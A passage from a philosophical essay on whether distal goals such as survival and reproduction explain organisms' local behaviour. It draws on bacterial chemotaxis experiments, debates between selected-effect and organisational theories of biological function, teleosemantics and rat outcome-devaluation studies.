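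Macnab and Koshland therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They changed the concentration of the amino acid serine around cells of *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, in about a fifth of a second. The concentration was then the same everywhere, so a cell comparing its two ends would have detected no difference. When the concentration rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled repeatedly. They took about 12 seconds to return to normal after the fall, but as long as five minutes after some increases.

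This return to normal while the concentration stays at its new level is called *adaptation*. (It differs from an evolutionary adaptation, which is a trait that natural selection has favoured.) Adaptation may not always be complete, since *E. coli* made much longer runs when Berg and Brown added serine to the whole solution.

Later experiments showed how far back the comparison goes. Researchers fixed cells to a glass surface by a single filament, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and released brief pulses of attractant nearby. For about a second after a pulse, anticlockwise rotation was more likely than usual, and for the next three seconds it was less likely, by the same total amount. Berg infers from this that the cell responds to the difference between the concentration over the past second and the concentration over the three seconds before that. If we simplify by giving every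 moment within each period equal weight, the comparison works as follows:

| Concentration (arbitrary units) | Average over the past second | Average over the 3 seconds before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Steady at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rising by 1 per second, now 100 | 99.5 | 97.5 | +2 |
| Falling by 1 per second, now 100 | 100.5 | 102.5 | −2 |

A positive difference makes the current run last longer, but a negative difference has almost no effect when changes are gradual, as they normally are for a swimming cell.

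Inside the cell, this comparison depends on a fast chemical process and a slower one. When attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, it quickly reduces the activity of CheY, a small protein that makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. Enzymes then chemically modify the receptors and gradually cancel this effect. Mutants that lack these enzymes show the first part of the response to a pulse but not the second, so by Berg's reasoning they should respond to a high concentration even when it isn't rising. A mutation affecting another protein, CheZ, makes the whole response about ten times slower. The fourth premise requires facts like these, which show that changing one of these parts changes how the cell behaves.

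Berg also describes a computer simulation that contains only the swimming speed, the timing of runs and tumbles, the comparison over four seconds, and the random turning of a small body in water. A hundred simulated cells drifted up a gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed. The simulation has no variable for food, growth or reproduction.

In 1974, Brown and Berg published an experiment that separates climbing a gradient from the comparison that normally produces the climb. They used an enzyme to generate an attractant, glutamate, throughout a solution. The concentration rose with time but was the same everywhere, so no direction was better than any other. The bacteria still made longer runs in every direction. As with the candle, the signal that normally accompanies movement to a better place was present without any such movement.

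### Food that does not attract, and attractants that do not feed

In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a chemical rather than the chemical itself. If they had been right, a bacterium would stop moving toward a sugar once it could no longer use it, and its movements would closely follow its nutrition. Julius Adler tested this idea and published his results in 1969, in a paper that Lecuit reproduces in part.

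Adler filled a capillary tube, 0.2 millimetres wide inside, with a solution of a test chemical and pushed its open end into a drop of liquid containing *E. coli*. After an hour at 30 °C, he took the tube out, washed the outside, and spread the contents on a plate. He counted the colonies the next day to estimate how many bacteria had swum into the tube, with an error of about 15 per cent. At the most effective concentration, glucose drew 187,000 bacteria into the tube. The bacteria responded to glucose at concentrations as low as about 4 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre.

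Glycerol did not attract *E. coli* at any concentration Adler tried, although the bacteria can live on it as their only source of carbon and energy. Pyruvate did not attract them either, although they used it readily and produce it when they digest serine, which attracted them strongly. A few other products of digestion attracted them weakly, and Adler thought this might be because these chemicals resemble the attractant aspartate. To check that the chemicals that failed to attract the bacteria were not disabling chemotaxis, he mixed them with attractants, and the bacteria still responded to the attractants.

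For the opposite case, Adler used two mutant strains that couldn't metabolise the sugar galactose. One had defective genes for three enzymes needed to use it, and the other lacked those genes. He purified the galactose to remove traces of other attractants, such as glucose. Both strains still swam strongly towards it. Normal bacteria also swam towards chemicals that were closely related to attractants but that they could barely metabolise. Adler concluded that bacteria detect the attractants themselves, using receptors that are separate from the enzymes that metabolise them. He also described mutants that were no longer attracted to a particular chemical but still metabolised it normally.

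So a cell may swim towards a sugar it can't eat and fail to swim towards food it can. The mutants swim into the galactose even though it doesn't nourish them, and therefore doesn't help them survive or reproduce. This supports the third premise with a case in which the organism's goals, if it has any, don't come from a designer.

### Executing adaptations

In the early 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar claim about organisms in general, including people. They argued that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an organism leaves. They reasoned that natural selection can only preserve mechanisms that tended to increase reproduction in the past, and that these mechanisms respond to whatever accompanied reproduction in past conditions. An animal goes on responding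 to those things even when they no longer accompany reproduction. People who use contraception, for example, don't lose their interest in sex.

An organism that executes its adaptations need not behave rigidly, because an adaptation may be a capacity to learn. Where the conditions it evolved in still hold, the organism may do exactly what a fitness maximiser would do. Finding that animals usually behave in ways that help them reproduce is therefore weak evidence against Tooby and Cosmides. The informative cases are those in which the signal and the benefit do not occur together, as with Adler's mutants.

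Okasha defends the biologists' habit of describing an organism as an agent with one overall goal, on the grounds that most of its traits do contribute to the same end. But he also gives cases where the habit would mislead them. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, causes infected ants to climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs. The climb is a mistake if judged by the ant's survival, and to explain it a biologist has to find out what the fluke does to the ant.

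### Past selection as part of the explanation

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that survival and reproduction do seem to explain the bacterium's organisation. If an organisation is explained by whatever would have altered it, then past selection explains this one, because bacteria with a different history of selection would have had different receptors and motors. And past selection favoured the bacterium's ancestors because they survived and reproduced.

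The objection is correct about history, as Berg's account of why runs last about a second illustrates. If a cell averaged the concentration over a much shorter time, chance fluctuations in the number of molecules would swamp the signal. If it averaged over a much longer time, it would tumble several times in the meantime, and the information would be out of date. Very long runs wouldn't solve this problem, because random collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds. So cells with quite different timings would probably have climbed gradients less well and left fewer descendants.

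But an answer of this kind concerns how the cell came to have its organisation. Two cells with the same parts in the same arrangement, in the same solution, will behave alike even if one has an ancestry going back billions of years and someone assembled the other yesterday. Past selection affects the cell's behaviour today only through the parts it now has.

Selection can also leave much about those parts undetermined. In 1967 John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl reported an experiment in which they repeatedly selected bacteria for staying put. They placed bacteria at the centre of a plate of soft, nutritious jelly, where normal cells spread outwards in rings as they use up the food. After 16 to 18 hours, they moved cells still at the centre to a fresh plate, and they did this ten times. Most of the resulting cells had no filaments. Some had filaments that didn't turn, and others had misshapen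 ones. A few swam well but did not follow gradients, and one of these, which the researchers studied closely, used up its food effectively and grew at the normal rate.

The history of selection explains why so many of the cells stayed near the centre. If the researchers had taken cells from the outermost ring instead, they would have kept good swimmers. But somebody who knew only that history would have to examine a given cell to tell whether it lacked filaments or had working ones that it didn't use to follow gradients.

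We should therefore restrict the claim to how a system produces its behaviour now. A distal goal such as reproduction may not explain that, although the reproductive success of the system's ancestors helps explain why it has its parts. Even this historical explanation cites the ancestors' reproduction, whereas the organism's distal goal is its own reproduction.

### Goals that explain without causing

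The philosopher Denis Walsh, and Fulda after him, raise the more fundamental objection that a goal can explain an action without being one of its causes. They accept that explanations depend on what would have happened if things had been different, but they deny that all such explanations are causal.

Suppose a cheetah turns left because the gazelle has turned left. If catching the gazelle had required turning right, the cheetah would have turned right. If it had been trying to do something else, such as reach its cubs, it would have moved differently. Fulda argues that counterfactual statements like these show that means depend on goals, just as others show that effects depend on causes. We can test this dependence by keeping the goal the same and changing the circumstances, or the other way round. The goal explains why the cheetah turned left rather than right, because catching the gazelle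 required turning left in those circumstances.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains Walsh's version by comparing it with explanations that cite a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation identifies a dependence between two things and makes it intelligible by describing how the parts produce the effect. An explanation by goals also identifies a dependence, but makes it intelligible by showing that the means are needed for the end, as an axe must be hard if it is to cut. Nahas borrows a contrast from William James, in which iron filings stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, while Romeo finds a way round a wall placed between him and Juliet.

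This account captures something that a description of mechanisms can miss. The cheetah and the amoeba have almost no machinery in common, but each changes its path when its prey does. A list of the cheetah's muscle contractions does not go far in explaining why so many different movements end at the prey. Some scientific explanations also seem to work without tracing causes. Nahas discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it will tend to have more grandchildren, so the ratio moves back towards equality. The explanation holds whatever the starting ratio was and whichever births brought it back.

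So the fourth premise should not be limited to causes. But Fulda's test may then give different results for a near goal and a distant one. Consider the bacteria that cannot use galactose. If the goal is to reach more galactose, the cells' movements pass the test, at least on average, because if you move the tube to the other side, the cells gather there. If the goal is to get food, they fail it, because the cells enter the tube even though there is nothing in it they can eat. Normal cells also fail it near a tube of glycerol, where getting more food would require them to swim in, and they don't. Similarly, in the house with the candle, the heater would run for longer if keeping the *sensor* at 20 °C required it, but not if keeping the *house* at 20 °C did.

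Fulda could reply in two ways. He claims only that the dependence holds other things being equal and over some range of conditions, and a mutant in a laboratory is arguably outside that range. He also allows that an action may count as the means to a goal if it is good enough, and perhaps it is good enough for *E. coli* to follow glucose and serine and come across glycerol by chance. The first reply is fair, but if ignoring nearby food can count as a good enough way to get food, it's hard to see what the bacterium could do that would count against the explanation.

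The disagreement is partly about the word "require". Fulda holds that mechanisms produce their effects whereas goals *require* their means, and that this is why goals set standards for judging those means. This fits the claim that a distal goal can set a standard. But a requirement does not explain what a system does unless the system would have acted differently under a different requirement. The heater ran for less than half of the time, although keeping the house warm required it to run for three-quarters.

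Whether a distal goal passes the test can also be a matter of degree. A cheetah that gives up a chase when it is exhausted, or hunts more when it has cubs to feed, adjusts to more of what survival and reproduction require than a bacterium does. Its fatigue and hunger are signals that usually correlate with those requirements. The wider the range of changes an animal adjusts to in this way, the stronger the case that the distal goal helps explain its behaviour. But reproduction still fails the test for a sterile cheetah chasing a gazelle.

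### People who aim at distant ends

The third premise is that local behaviour *often* continues where it no longer serves the distal goal, but sometimes it stops. For example, a woman might take folic acid every morning and track her cycle because she wants to have a child. If her doctor tells her that she cannot conceive, she will probably stop doing both. Having offspring is as remote from taking a vitamin tablet as it is from the cheetah's chase, but the woman's behaviour changes when she learns that it no longer serves that goal.

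Unlike the bacterium, she represents the distant goal. She has an idea of having a child and some beliefs about what would bring it about, and these affect what she does this morning. (Whether other animals represent goals in this way is disputed.) Her wanting a child is therefore a good explanation of why she takes the tablet now. The central claim is true of some systems and some behaviour, but not of everything that has a distal goal.

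Even here, her behaviour depends on what she believes and not directly on whether she will have a child. If the laboratory mixes up her test results with someone else's and tells her that she can conceive when she can't, she will keep taking the tablets. If it wrongly tells her that she can't conceive, she may stop taking them.

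## Where the standard comes from: natural selection or self-maintenance

The woman taking folic acid supplied her own standard of success by wanting a child, and the people in the cold house supplied one for their heater. Nobody supplies a standard for a bacterium, yet a biologist may say that its receptor is defective, just as a doctor may say that a heart with a leaking valve is working badly. If these statements are true, something other than a person's wishes must make them true.

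Philosophers who want a naturalistic answer, one that relies only on the kinds of fact that the sciences recognise, have mostly given one of two. Some say that hearts ought to pump because past natural selection favoured hearts that did. Others say that a heart ought to pump because its pumping now keeps the animal, including the heart itself, from breaking down.

### What hearts were selected for

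Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. However, this definition counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, so Wright's definition makes letting out gas its function, which it is not.

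The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander excluded such cases by requiring a history of inheritance. In Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Buller quotes her full definition. Suppose that X is an item, such as a heart, in an organism O. X has the function of doing F if:

1. items of X's type did F in O's ancestors;
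2. their doing F contributed to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and those of their relatives; and
3. their doing F caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

Philosophers call this a *selected-effect function*. Millikan's version ties functions to copying in general, and she intended it to cover tools as well as organs.

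Justin Garson explains the appeal of the theory with zebra stripes, which probably deter biting flies. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, which sounds as though an effect of the stripes had produced them. But the explanation refers to stripes that benefited earlier zebras, just as long legs benefited the cheetah's ancestors.

The definition allows for malfunction because it refers to what items of X's *type* did, not what X does. A heart that has stopped is still a heart, by descent and development, so it still has the function of pumping and is failing to perform it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argued that definitions without history fail for items like this, which cannot do what they are for.

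The standard also doesn't depend on what usually happens. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today. A trait can also do some good without performing its function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines an insect whose camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares away a bird. The camouflage saves the insect without performing its function, which is to hide the insect.

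### What a heart does for itself

On the *organisational account*, an organism's goals and functions come from how its parts maintain one another and the whole. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use the current organisation of a living system to explain both why its parts are there and what norms apply to them. The central idea is *closure of constraints*, which Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, sets out in detail. With the heart as the example, it goes like this:

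1. A *process* is a physical or chemical change, such as the flow of blood. A *constraint* is something that channels a process while staying much the same itself for as long as the process takes. During a single beat, the heart drives blood round the body and hardly changes.
2. Over a longer period, the heart is itself the product of processes. Its cells continually break down and rebuild their own material, and they need oxygen to do so.
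3. Other constraints channel those processes. The lungs take in oxygen, and the blood vessels carry it to the heart muscle.
4. The lungs and vessels need rebuilding too, and their cells live on the oxygen in the blood that the heart pumps.

The heart and lungs depend on each other. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps to maintain at least one other (Montévil and Mossio 2015).

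Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a goal-directed system must constrain itself, so that the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions of its own existence. Many natural cycles don't meet this requirement. In the water cycle, for example, water evaporates from the sea, falls on the mountains and runs back down. The mountains channel the water somewhat as a heart channels blood, but the rain wears the mountains away instead of rebuilding them.

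Organisational theorists say that an organism's goal is its own continuation. Mossio and Bich, quoted by Cuciniello, say of organisms that "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". A heart's beating is part of the reason there is still a heart to beat. When we say that it beats *in order to* keep the body going, we pick out an effect of the beating that helps to explain why the beating continues. No future event has to act on the present, because past beats have already helped to keep the heart going. Together, all the organism's parts keep the same organisation in existence.

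The standard comes from the same dependence. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard wrote of "functional presuppositions", meaning that each part can work only if other parts are working too. The heart can work only if the lungs are taking in oxygen, and the lungs can work only if the heart is beating at a suitable rate. If one part fails by more than the system can absorb, the others fail in turn.

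Capraru suggests in *Teleological functional explanations* that the self-maintenance theory is arguably another historical theory, since it also explains a part's presence by its effects. Neander explains a heart's presence by the pumping of ancestors' hearts, while Mossio and his colleagues explain it by that same heart's pumping up to a moment ago.

### Five test cases

The organisational account can explain why a weak heart is malfunctioning, because the heart pumps less blood than the brain and kidneys need. A heart that *cannot* pump is harder for the account to explain. Suppose a patient's heart has stopped for good and a mechanical pump has kept her alive for a year. Her other organs now depend on the pump. If functions come only from present organisation, her heart seems to have no function left, and so it isn't malfunctioning. On the selected-effect theory, it is still malfunctioning,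 because it fails to do what hearts are for.

An organisational theorist could reply that bodies compensate for losses. In Cuciniello's example, a person loses a kidney and the other grows to meet the body's needs. The demand from the rest of the body is what matters there, not how many kidneys people usually have. But in the patient's case, this reply shows only that *something* has to circulate her blood. To show that her heart should, the theorist would have to mention how her body used to work or how other people's bodies work, so the standard would no longer come from her present organisation alone.

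The accounts conflict more clearly over a healthy goat born with two legs. In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that had no working front legs from birth. It hopped on its hind legs and developed unusual bones and muscles to match. Cuciniello points out that a two-legged goat is defective by an evolutionary standard, since goats normally have four legs. If the standard is instead whether the parts maintain a living whole, whatever its shape, the goat is on a par with its four-legged relatives.

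A selected-effect theorist can reply that the fault lies in the process that should have built the front legs, and that an animal with a fault may still do well. That is surely right, and biologists need this idea of a fault when they study what went wrong before birth. But a defect in this sense needn't be bad for the goat, so anyone who wants a standard for how well the goat itself is doing has a reason to prefer the organisational answer.

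Suppose a mutation gave stripes to a single ancestor of today's zebras, and the stripes kept flies away. On Neander's definition, those first stripes had no function, because no earlier stripes had benefited any animal. The stripes of that animal's descendants did have a function, although they looked the same and had the same effect. Organisational theorists can attribute a function to a trait as soon as it helps to maintain the animal.

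Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses a related objection, that selection cannot give functions to things that first appear within one lifetime, such as a person's concept of democracy. Millikan's work contains an answer. Millikan (2021) observes that a copying machine may have a function that no copying machine ever had before. Its general function is to copy whatever someone puts on it, so if someone puts a new drawing on it, its function is to copy that drawing. Similarly, people inherit a general capacity to form concepts, and their own experience determines which concepts it should produce. This explains how a concept of democracy can have a function, but it doesn't explain how the first stripes could, since no inherited mechanism had the function of producing them. The theorist can accept that the first stripes were a lucky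 accident, since natural selection normally gets its material from such accidents.

Traits can also lose functions. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew, yet flight is no longer a function of those wings. Some selected-effect theorists count only recent selection, but Capraru thinks nobody has yet explained how a trait can lack a function whose past performance helped cause the trait. The organisational account easily explains the loss, because flight no longer helps keep ostriches alive.

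In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect theory its heart has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Many people find that absurd, since a doctor would treat the copy as she would treat Davidson. Organisational theorists can say that the copy's heart and lungs almost immediately acquire functions, because they begin to maintain each other.

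Capraru accepts the conclusion about Swampman and cites Neander's arguments that it is less strange than it seems. Millikan has a more general reply, because she offered something closer to a theoretical definition of "function" than an analysis of what people mean by the word. A chemist who defines gold by its atomic structure need not worry that someone would call a good imitation "gold". Neander disagreed and defended the theory as an analysis of the concept that working biologists use, though they have never had to classify a Swampman.

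Davidson and his copy would behave the same way, as would a cell with a long ancestry and an identical cell assembled yesterday. But on the selected-effect theory, a standard applies to only one member of each pair.

The last case is reproduction that harms the parent, as when Pacific salmon die soon after spawning. Selected-effect theorists can explain this, since selection can favour a trait that leads to more offspring even if it kills the parent. But if a salmon's goal is its own continuation, spawning looks like a failure. Capraru reports an argument by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez that the organisational account cannot explain the functions of eggs and sperm without becoming the historical theory. Capraru's own example is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that alters the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps it spread. The altered behaviour clearly has a function, even though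 it maintains neither the mouse nor the combination of mouse and parasite.

Organisational theorists usually respond by enlarging the system. Cuciniello writes that Cristian Saborido and his colleagues extend self-maintenance across generations, so that parent and offspring belong to one organisation that persists when the parent dies. This gives the salmon's eggs a function, but it also changes the goal from the salmon's survival to the continuation of its line, which is close to what selected-effect theorists had in mind. These theorists then have to explain why the larger system is the right one to consider when the salmon spawns but not when it flees from a bear.

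### Flies, food or fitness

Someone who accepts natural selection as the source of the standard still has to say which effect sets it. A frog snaps at flies, and also at other small dark things that move. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why the state in the frog's brain that triggers the snap should count as representing flies rather than small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a moving speck of dirt gets no food, but it has made a mistake only if the state represents flies.

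Papineau defends teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its biological function. His initial reply to Fodor is that frogs gained nothing by catching dirt, so the frog's state is for catching insects. But he notices that frogs also gained nothing from insects they caught but did not swallow, swallowed but did not digest, or digested without going on to reproduce. So the state could equally be for filling the stomach, getting nutrients or reproducing, because all these descriptions fit the same evolutionary history.

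To stop the slide, Papineau borrows an idea from a 1995 paper by Neander. Each part of a body has a *specific function*, which is the most immediate effect it ought to have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. The heart, lungs and blood vessels all help to circulate oxygen, but the heart's specific function is to pump. If oxygen isn't circulating, the heart may be pumping as it should and the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the insect, even if the frog can't swallow the insect. Papineau concludes that the state in the frog's brain represents a flying insect.

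Neander concluded instead that the frog's visual state represents a small dark thing. Papineau traces this to her assumption that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful. A frog that snaps at a passing speck of mud has nothing wrong with its eyes or nerves, so on her view it has not misrepresented anything. Papineau rejects the assumption. He seems right that a part can be in good order and still fail at what it is for, as healthy sperm do when they never reach an egg, although Neander could deny that such a failure is a malfunction.

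Millikan instead distinguishes the system that produces a signal from the "consumer" that acts on it, and holds that the signal represents whatever condition makes the consumer's action succeed. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Looking up protects a monkey only if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Similarly, snapping helps the frog only if it catches something edible. So for Millikan the frog's signal represents a fly, or more exactly food, and a frog that snaps at dirt is in error.

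Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue that answers like Millikan's are implausible. A mutation gives a kimu a tendency to approach red things. It climbs hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and so avoids the snorf, predators that hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing. If a state represents whatever makes the behaviour it causes successful, the state that red light produces in the kimu represents the absence of snorf, although the kimu's eyes detect only redness. Papineau finds this tolerable for a creature whose response to red has no other use. If the same state also helped the creature find apples, he would be willing to say that the state represents red.

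The kimu, the frog and the plankton all respond to one thing and benefit from another. Neander's answer closely follows what the animal responds to, which is useful to a physiologist looking for the sensor. Millikan's closely follows what benefits the animal, so it can count more responses as mistakes. Adler's mutant bacteria swim towards galactose they cannot use. This is a mistake by a standard like Millikan's but not by one like Neander's, though the choice of standard makes no difference to how the bacteria swim.

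### The tadpole and the frog

On the organisational account, the frog's goal is to maintain its own organisation. But the frog was once a tadpole, and its own regulatory systems dismantled its gills and tail and built lungs and legs. If the tadpole's goal was to keep the organisation it had, those systems worked against that goal.

Cuciniello uses cases of this kind to distinguish two versions of the account. In the *minimal model*, the parts maintain a stable set of relations, and the system absorbs disturbances and returns to its earlier state. Cuciniello argues that this version naturalises teleology, meaning that it shows how purposes can exist in a world of ordinary causes. The whole on which the parts depend is just the network of relations between them, and these relations can stay the same while matter passes through the body. This also answers Thomas Teufel's argument that a whole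 cannot be both the cause and the effect of its parts. But in this model an organism's only goal is to stay as it is, which fits physiology much better than development.

Leonardo Bich, who helped to develop the account, now agrees that closure of constraints is too narrow a basis for it. In *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024), he turns to regulatory control, and Cuciniello calls the result the *regulative model*. In this model, some parts of an organism regulate others and can move the organism from one way of maintaining itself to another. Bich and Derek Skillings apply this to development. On their view, a tadpole maintains itself at every stage and regulates its own changes from one stage to the next, but it does not have the goal of becoming a frog.

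This gives organisms more varied goals, but Cuciniello thinks it struggles to remain naturalistic. If the relations between the parts change so much, it's unclear what has maintained *itself*. The philosopher Tiago Rama objects that what a tadpole needs now does not explain why it turns into a frog. It is also unclear what standard applies to regulatory parts. In the minimal model, each part should do whatever the others need from it, but regulatory parts work with some independence from the parts they control, so those needs do not determine how the regulatory parts should work.

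Organisational theorists sometimes say that the norms for these regulatory parts come from evolution. That would mean natural selection sets the organism's goals after all. To avoid this conclusion, Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating the lineage as a larger organised system whose members help shape their own evolution. Organisational theorists moved towards a similar view to account for the salmon's eggs.

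### Mistakes in action

A biologist can study errors without choosing between these accounts. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) connects the standard to what organisms, and systems within them, do in their environments. It assumes that there are survival goals, such as feeding, avoiding predators and fighting infection, and argues that an action must be reliable, accurate, timely and effective to serve them. An action can go wrong in each of these respects.

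Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A clot should form when a blood vessel is damaged, and not otherwise. But platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which Hill and colleagues call a *marker*. Injury reliably exposes platelets to this sequence. Because platelets respond to the marker and not to the injury, they can form a clot where there should be none and block an artery.

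A small dark speck is a marker for a fly in much the same way. So we can say that the speck triggers the frog's snap and that the snap is a mistake if there is no fly. Hill and colleagues add that a marker's physical structure is arbitrary, since another equally reliable structure would do as well. We therefore can't infer what platelets respond to from the standard for clotting.

They leave aside the debate over whether norms are part of nature, and claim only that biological mistakes are observable and open to experiment. That seems enough for medical research. However, an experiment that shows what makes platelets clot can't show that a particular clot is a mistake. Calling it a mistake assumes that the patient's survival is the standard, and the historical and organisational accounts were meant to justify that assumption.

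### Moving the parts around

Hill and colleagues apply their analysis to the clotting system as well as to whole animals. Bourrat and Barron are stricter about which things are candidates for having goals. They propose a thought experiment in which we move an entity elsewhere in its biologically normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. If it could do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goal belongs to the larger thing.

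A human gene fails this test because the cell would not copy it unless it were put back in a suitable place in the DNA. A heart fails because a surgeon would have to reconnect it. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, such as the honeybee colonies that beekeepers routinely move. Many kinds of cell do fairly well, but the long motor neurons of large animals do not. A more surprising candidate is the autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that codes for the proteins it needs to copy itself elsewhere in the genome.

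The result depends on which environment we choose. A chromosome passes, in a limited sense, if we move it around within the nucleus, but it fails if we move it around the whole cell. Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that the choice is to some degree arbitrary. The problem arises even for animals, since a newborn cheetah would die almost anywhere except beside its mother, much as a skin graft dies without a blood supply. Their criterion also varies on whether a system must reproduce. At one point they say that anything able to maintain itself is at least a candidate, but their summary also requires reproduction, which would exclude the sterile cheetah.

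The test doesn't identify a candidate's goals, but it suggests we should be careful about attributing goals to a heart. If a heart cannot have goals of its own, pumping is its function but not its goal, and the standard it fails to meet when it stops has to come from the animal or from the animal's ancestry.

### An "ought" or a way of sorting

*Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations* (Bauer 2015) considers the sentence "Fire exits are unblocked" in a building where something is blocking them. The sentence is false if it is a report, but if it is a rule, the blocked exits violate it. Similarly, if "hearts pump blood" expresses a real "ought", a heart that doesn't pump must fail to meet a standard, and not just be a counterexample to a biologist's generalisation.

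The selected-effect theory does not seem to provide this, and not all its defenders claim that it does. Capraru quotes Millikan's remark that normative terms can indicate "any kind of measure from which actual departures are possible", so that even an average is a norm. Capraru agrees that norms based on a trait's origins are not prescriptive. They distinguish hearts that do what earlier hearts were selected for from hearts that don't. This is less arbitrary than sorting hearts by weight, because it uses the effect that explains why hearts exist at all. But it gives no one a reason to want the heart to succeed. We don't think parasites ought to get into our blood, even though selection has favoured those that are good at it.

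The organisational account comes closer, because it makes a difference to the animal whether its heart pumps. If the heart stops, the animal dies and the heart decays with it. So the heart must pump *if* the animal is to go on living. This becomes an unconditional "ought" only if the animal ought to go on living, and the fact that its parts maintain one another does not establish that. A flame needs oxygen to keep burning, but nobody thinks it ought to keep burning. An organisational theorist can reply that a flame has no distinct parts that maintain one another. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why having such parts should turn a condition for persisting into an obligation to persist.

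Bauer looks for a natural equivalent of correction. He requires a state from which things can deviate and an arrangement that returns them to it when they do. But the thermostat with the faulty sensor meets both conditions, so its norm would be 23 °C.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies thinks biologists should not take talk of norms literally, because it is only a device for helping human minds cope with complicated things. Bauer replies that animals seem to make errors, as when a bird mistakes a window for open space and flies into it, and that such errors would be impossible without real norms. Davies could accept this and explain the collision by the light from the glass and the state of the bird's nervous system, without saying that the bird got anything wrong.

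A distal goal can set a standard in the sense that matters for the cheetah even if there is no "ought" in nature, as long as there is some principled way to sort outcomes into successes and failures. This classification can also help scientists explain how a body works now. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander, 2017) argues that physiologists use normal functions to explain how complex systems operate, even if those functions come from past selection and lack the relevant causal power. A cardiologist who knows that a valve should close completely knows where to look when blood leaks backwards. But the gap in the patient's valve causes the leak, and the same gap would cause the same leak in Swampman, who has no history of selection.

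## What does explain the local behaviour: represented goals, nested goals and external fields

Past selection helps explain why a cheetah can turn quickly, and survival may be the standard by which we judge its chases. But to explain why it swerved left a moment ago, we need something that was affecting its movement at that moment.

Psychologists often look for a *representation* of the goal, a state in the animal's brain that stands for an outcome and helps guide the animal towards it. Barandiaran and Rama look at the links between near goals and the further goals they serve. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for a larger structure that surrounds and guides the animal. Each proposal implies that changing some particular thing would change the behaviour, and in several cases researchers have tested this experimentally.

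### Rats that no longer want the food

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it will probably press again. It may have learned that pressing produces pellets, and want a pellet. Or each pellet may have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that seeing the lever now triggers the movement. In the second case, past pellets explain how the connection formed, but the rat presses without representing a pellet. The two kinds of rat could press at the same rate.

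*Outcome devaluation* is a way to tell whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or because the lever triggers pressing. An experimenter trains the rat to press the lever for food, then makes the food unattractive while the lever is out of reach. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. If the rat presses because it wants the food, it should press less from the start of the test. If the lever triggers pressing, the rat should press as before, because making the food unattractive hasn't changed the connection between the lever and pressing. The test has to omit the food because a rat that received a disgusting pellet after each press could learn from that to stop.

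In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment of this kind. Their rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet and received another type free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then taught one group to avoid the pellets they had worked for, and a second group to avoid the free pellets, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In the test without food, the first group pressed less than the second. Since both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one food, feeling unwell or disliking the box could not explain the difference.

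In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla showed that the effect can be specific to one action. Their rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats mainly cut back on the action that had earned it.

Adams then varied the amount of training in an experiment he published in 1982. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. At each level of training, one group became ill soon after eating the pellets and developed an aversion to them, while a control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times and kept its taste for the pellets. Among the rats trained for 100 presses, those with the aversion pressed less than their controls. Among those trained for 500, the rats with the aversion pressed about as much as their controls, although they would no longer eat the pellets.

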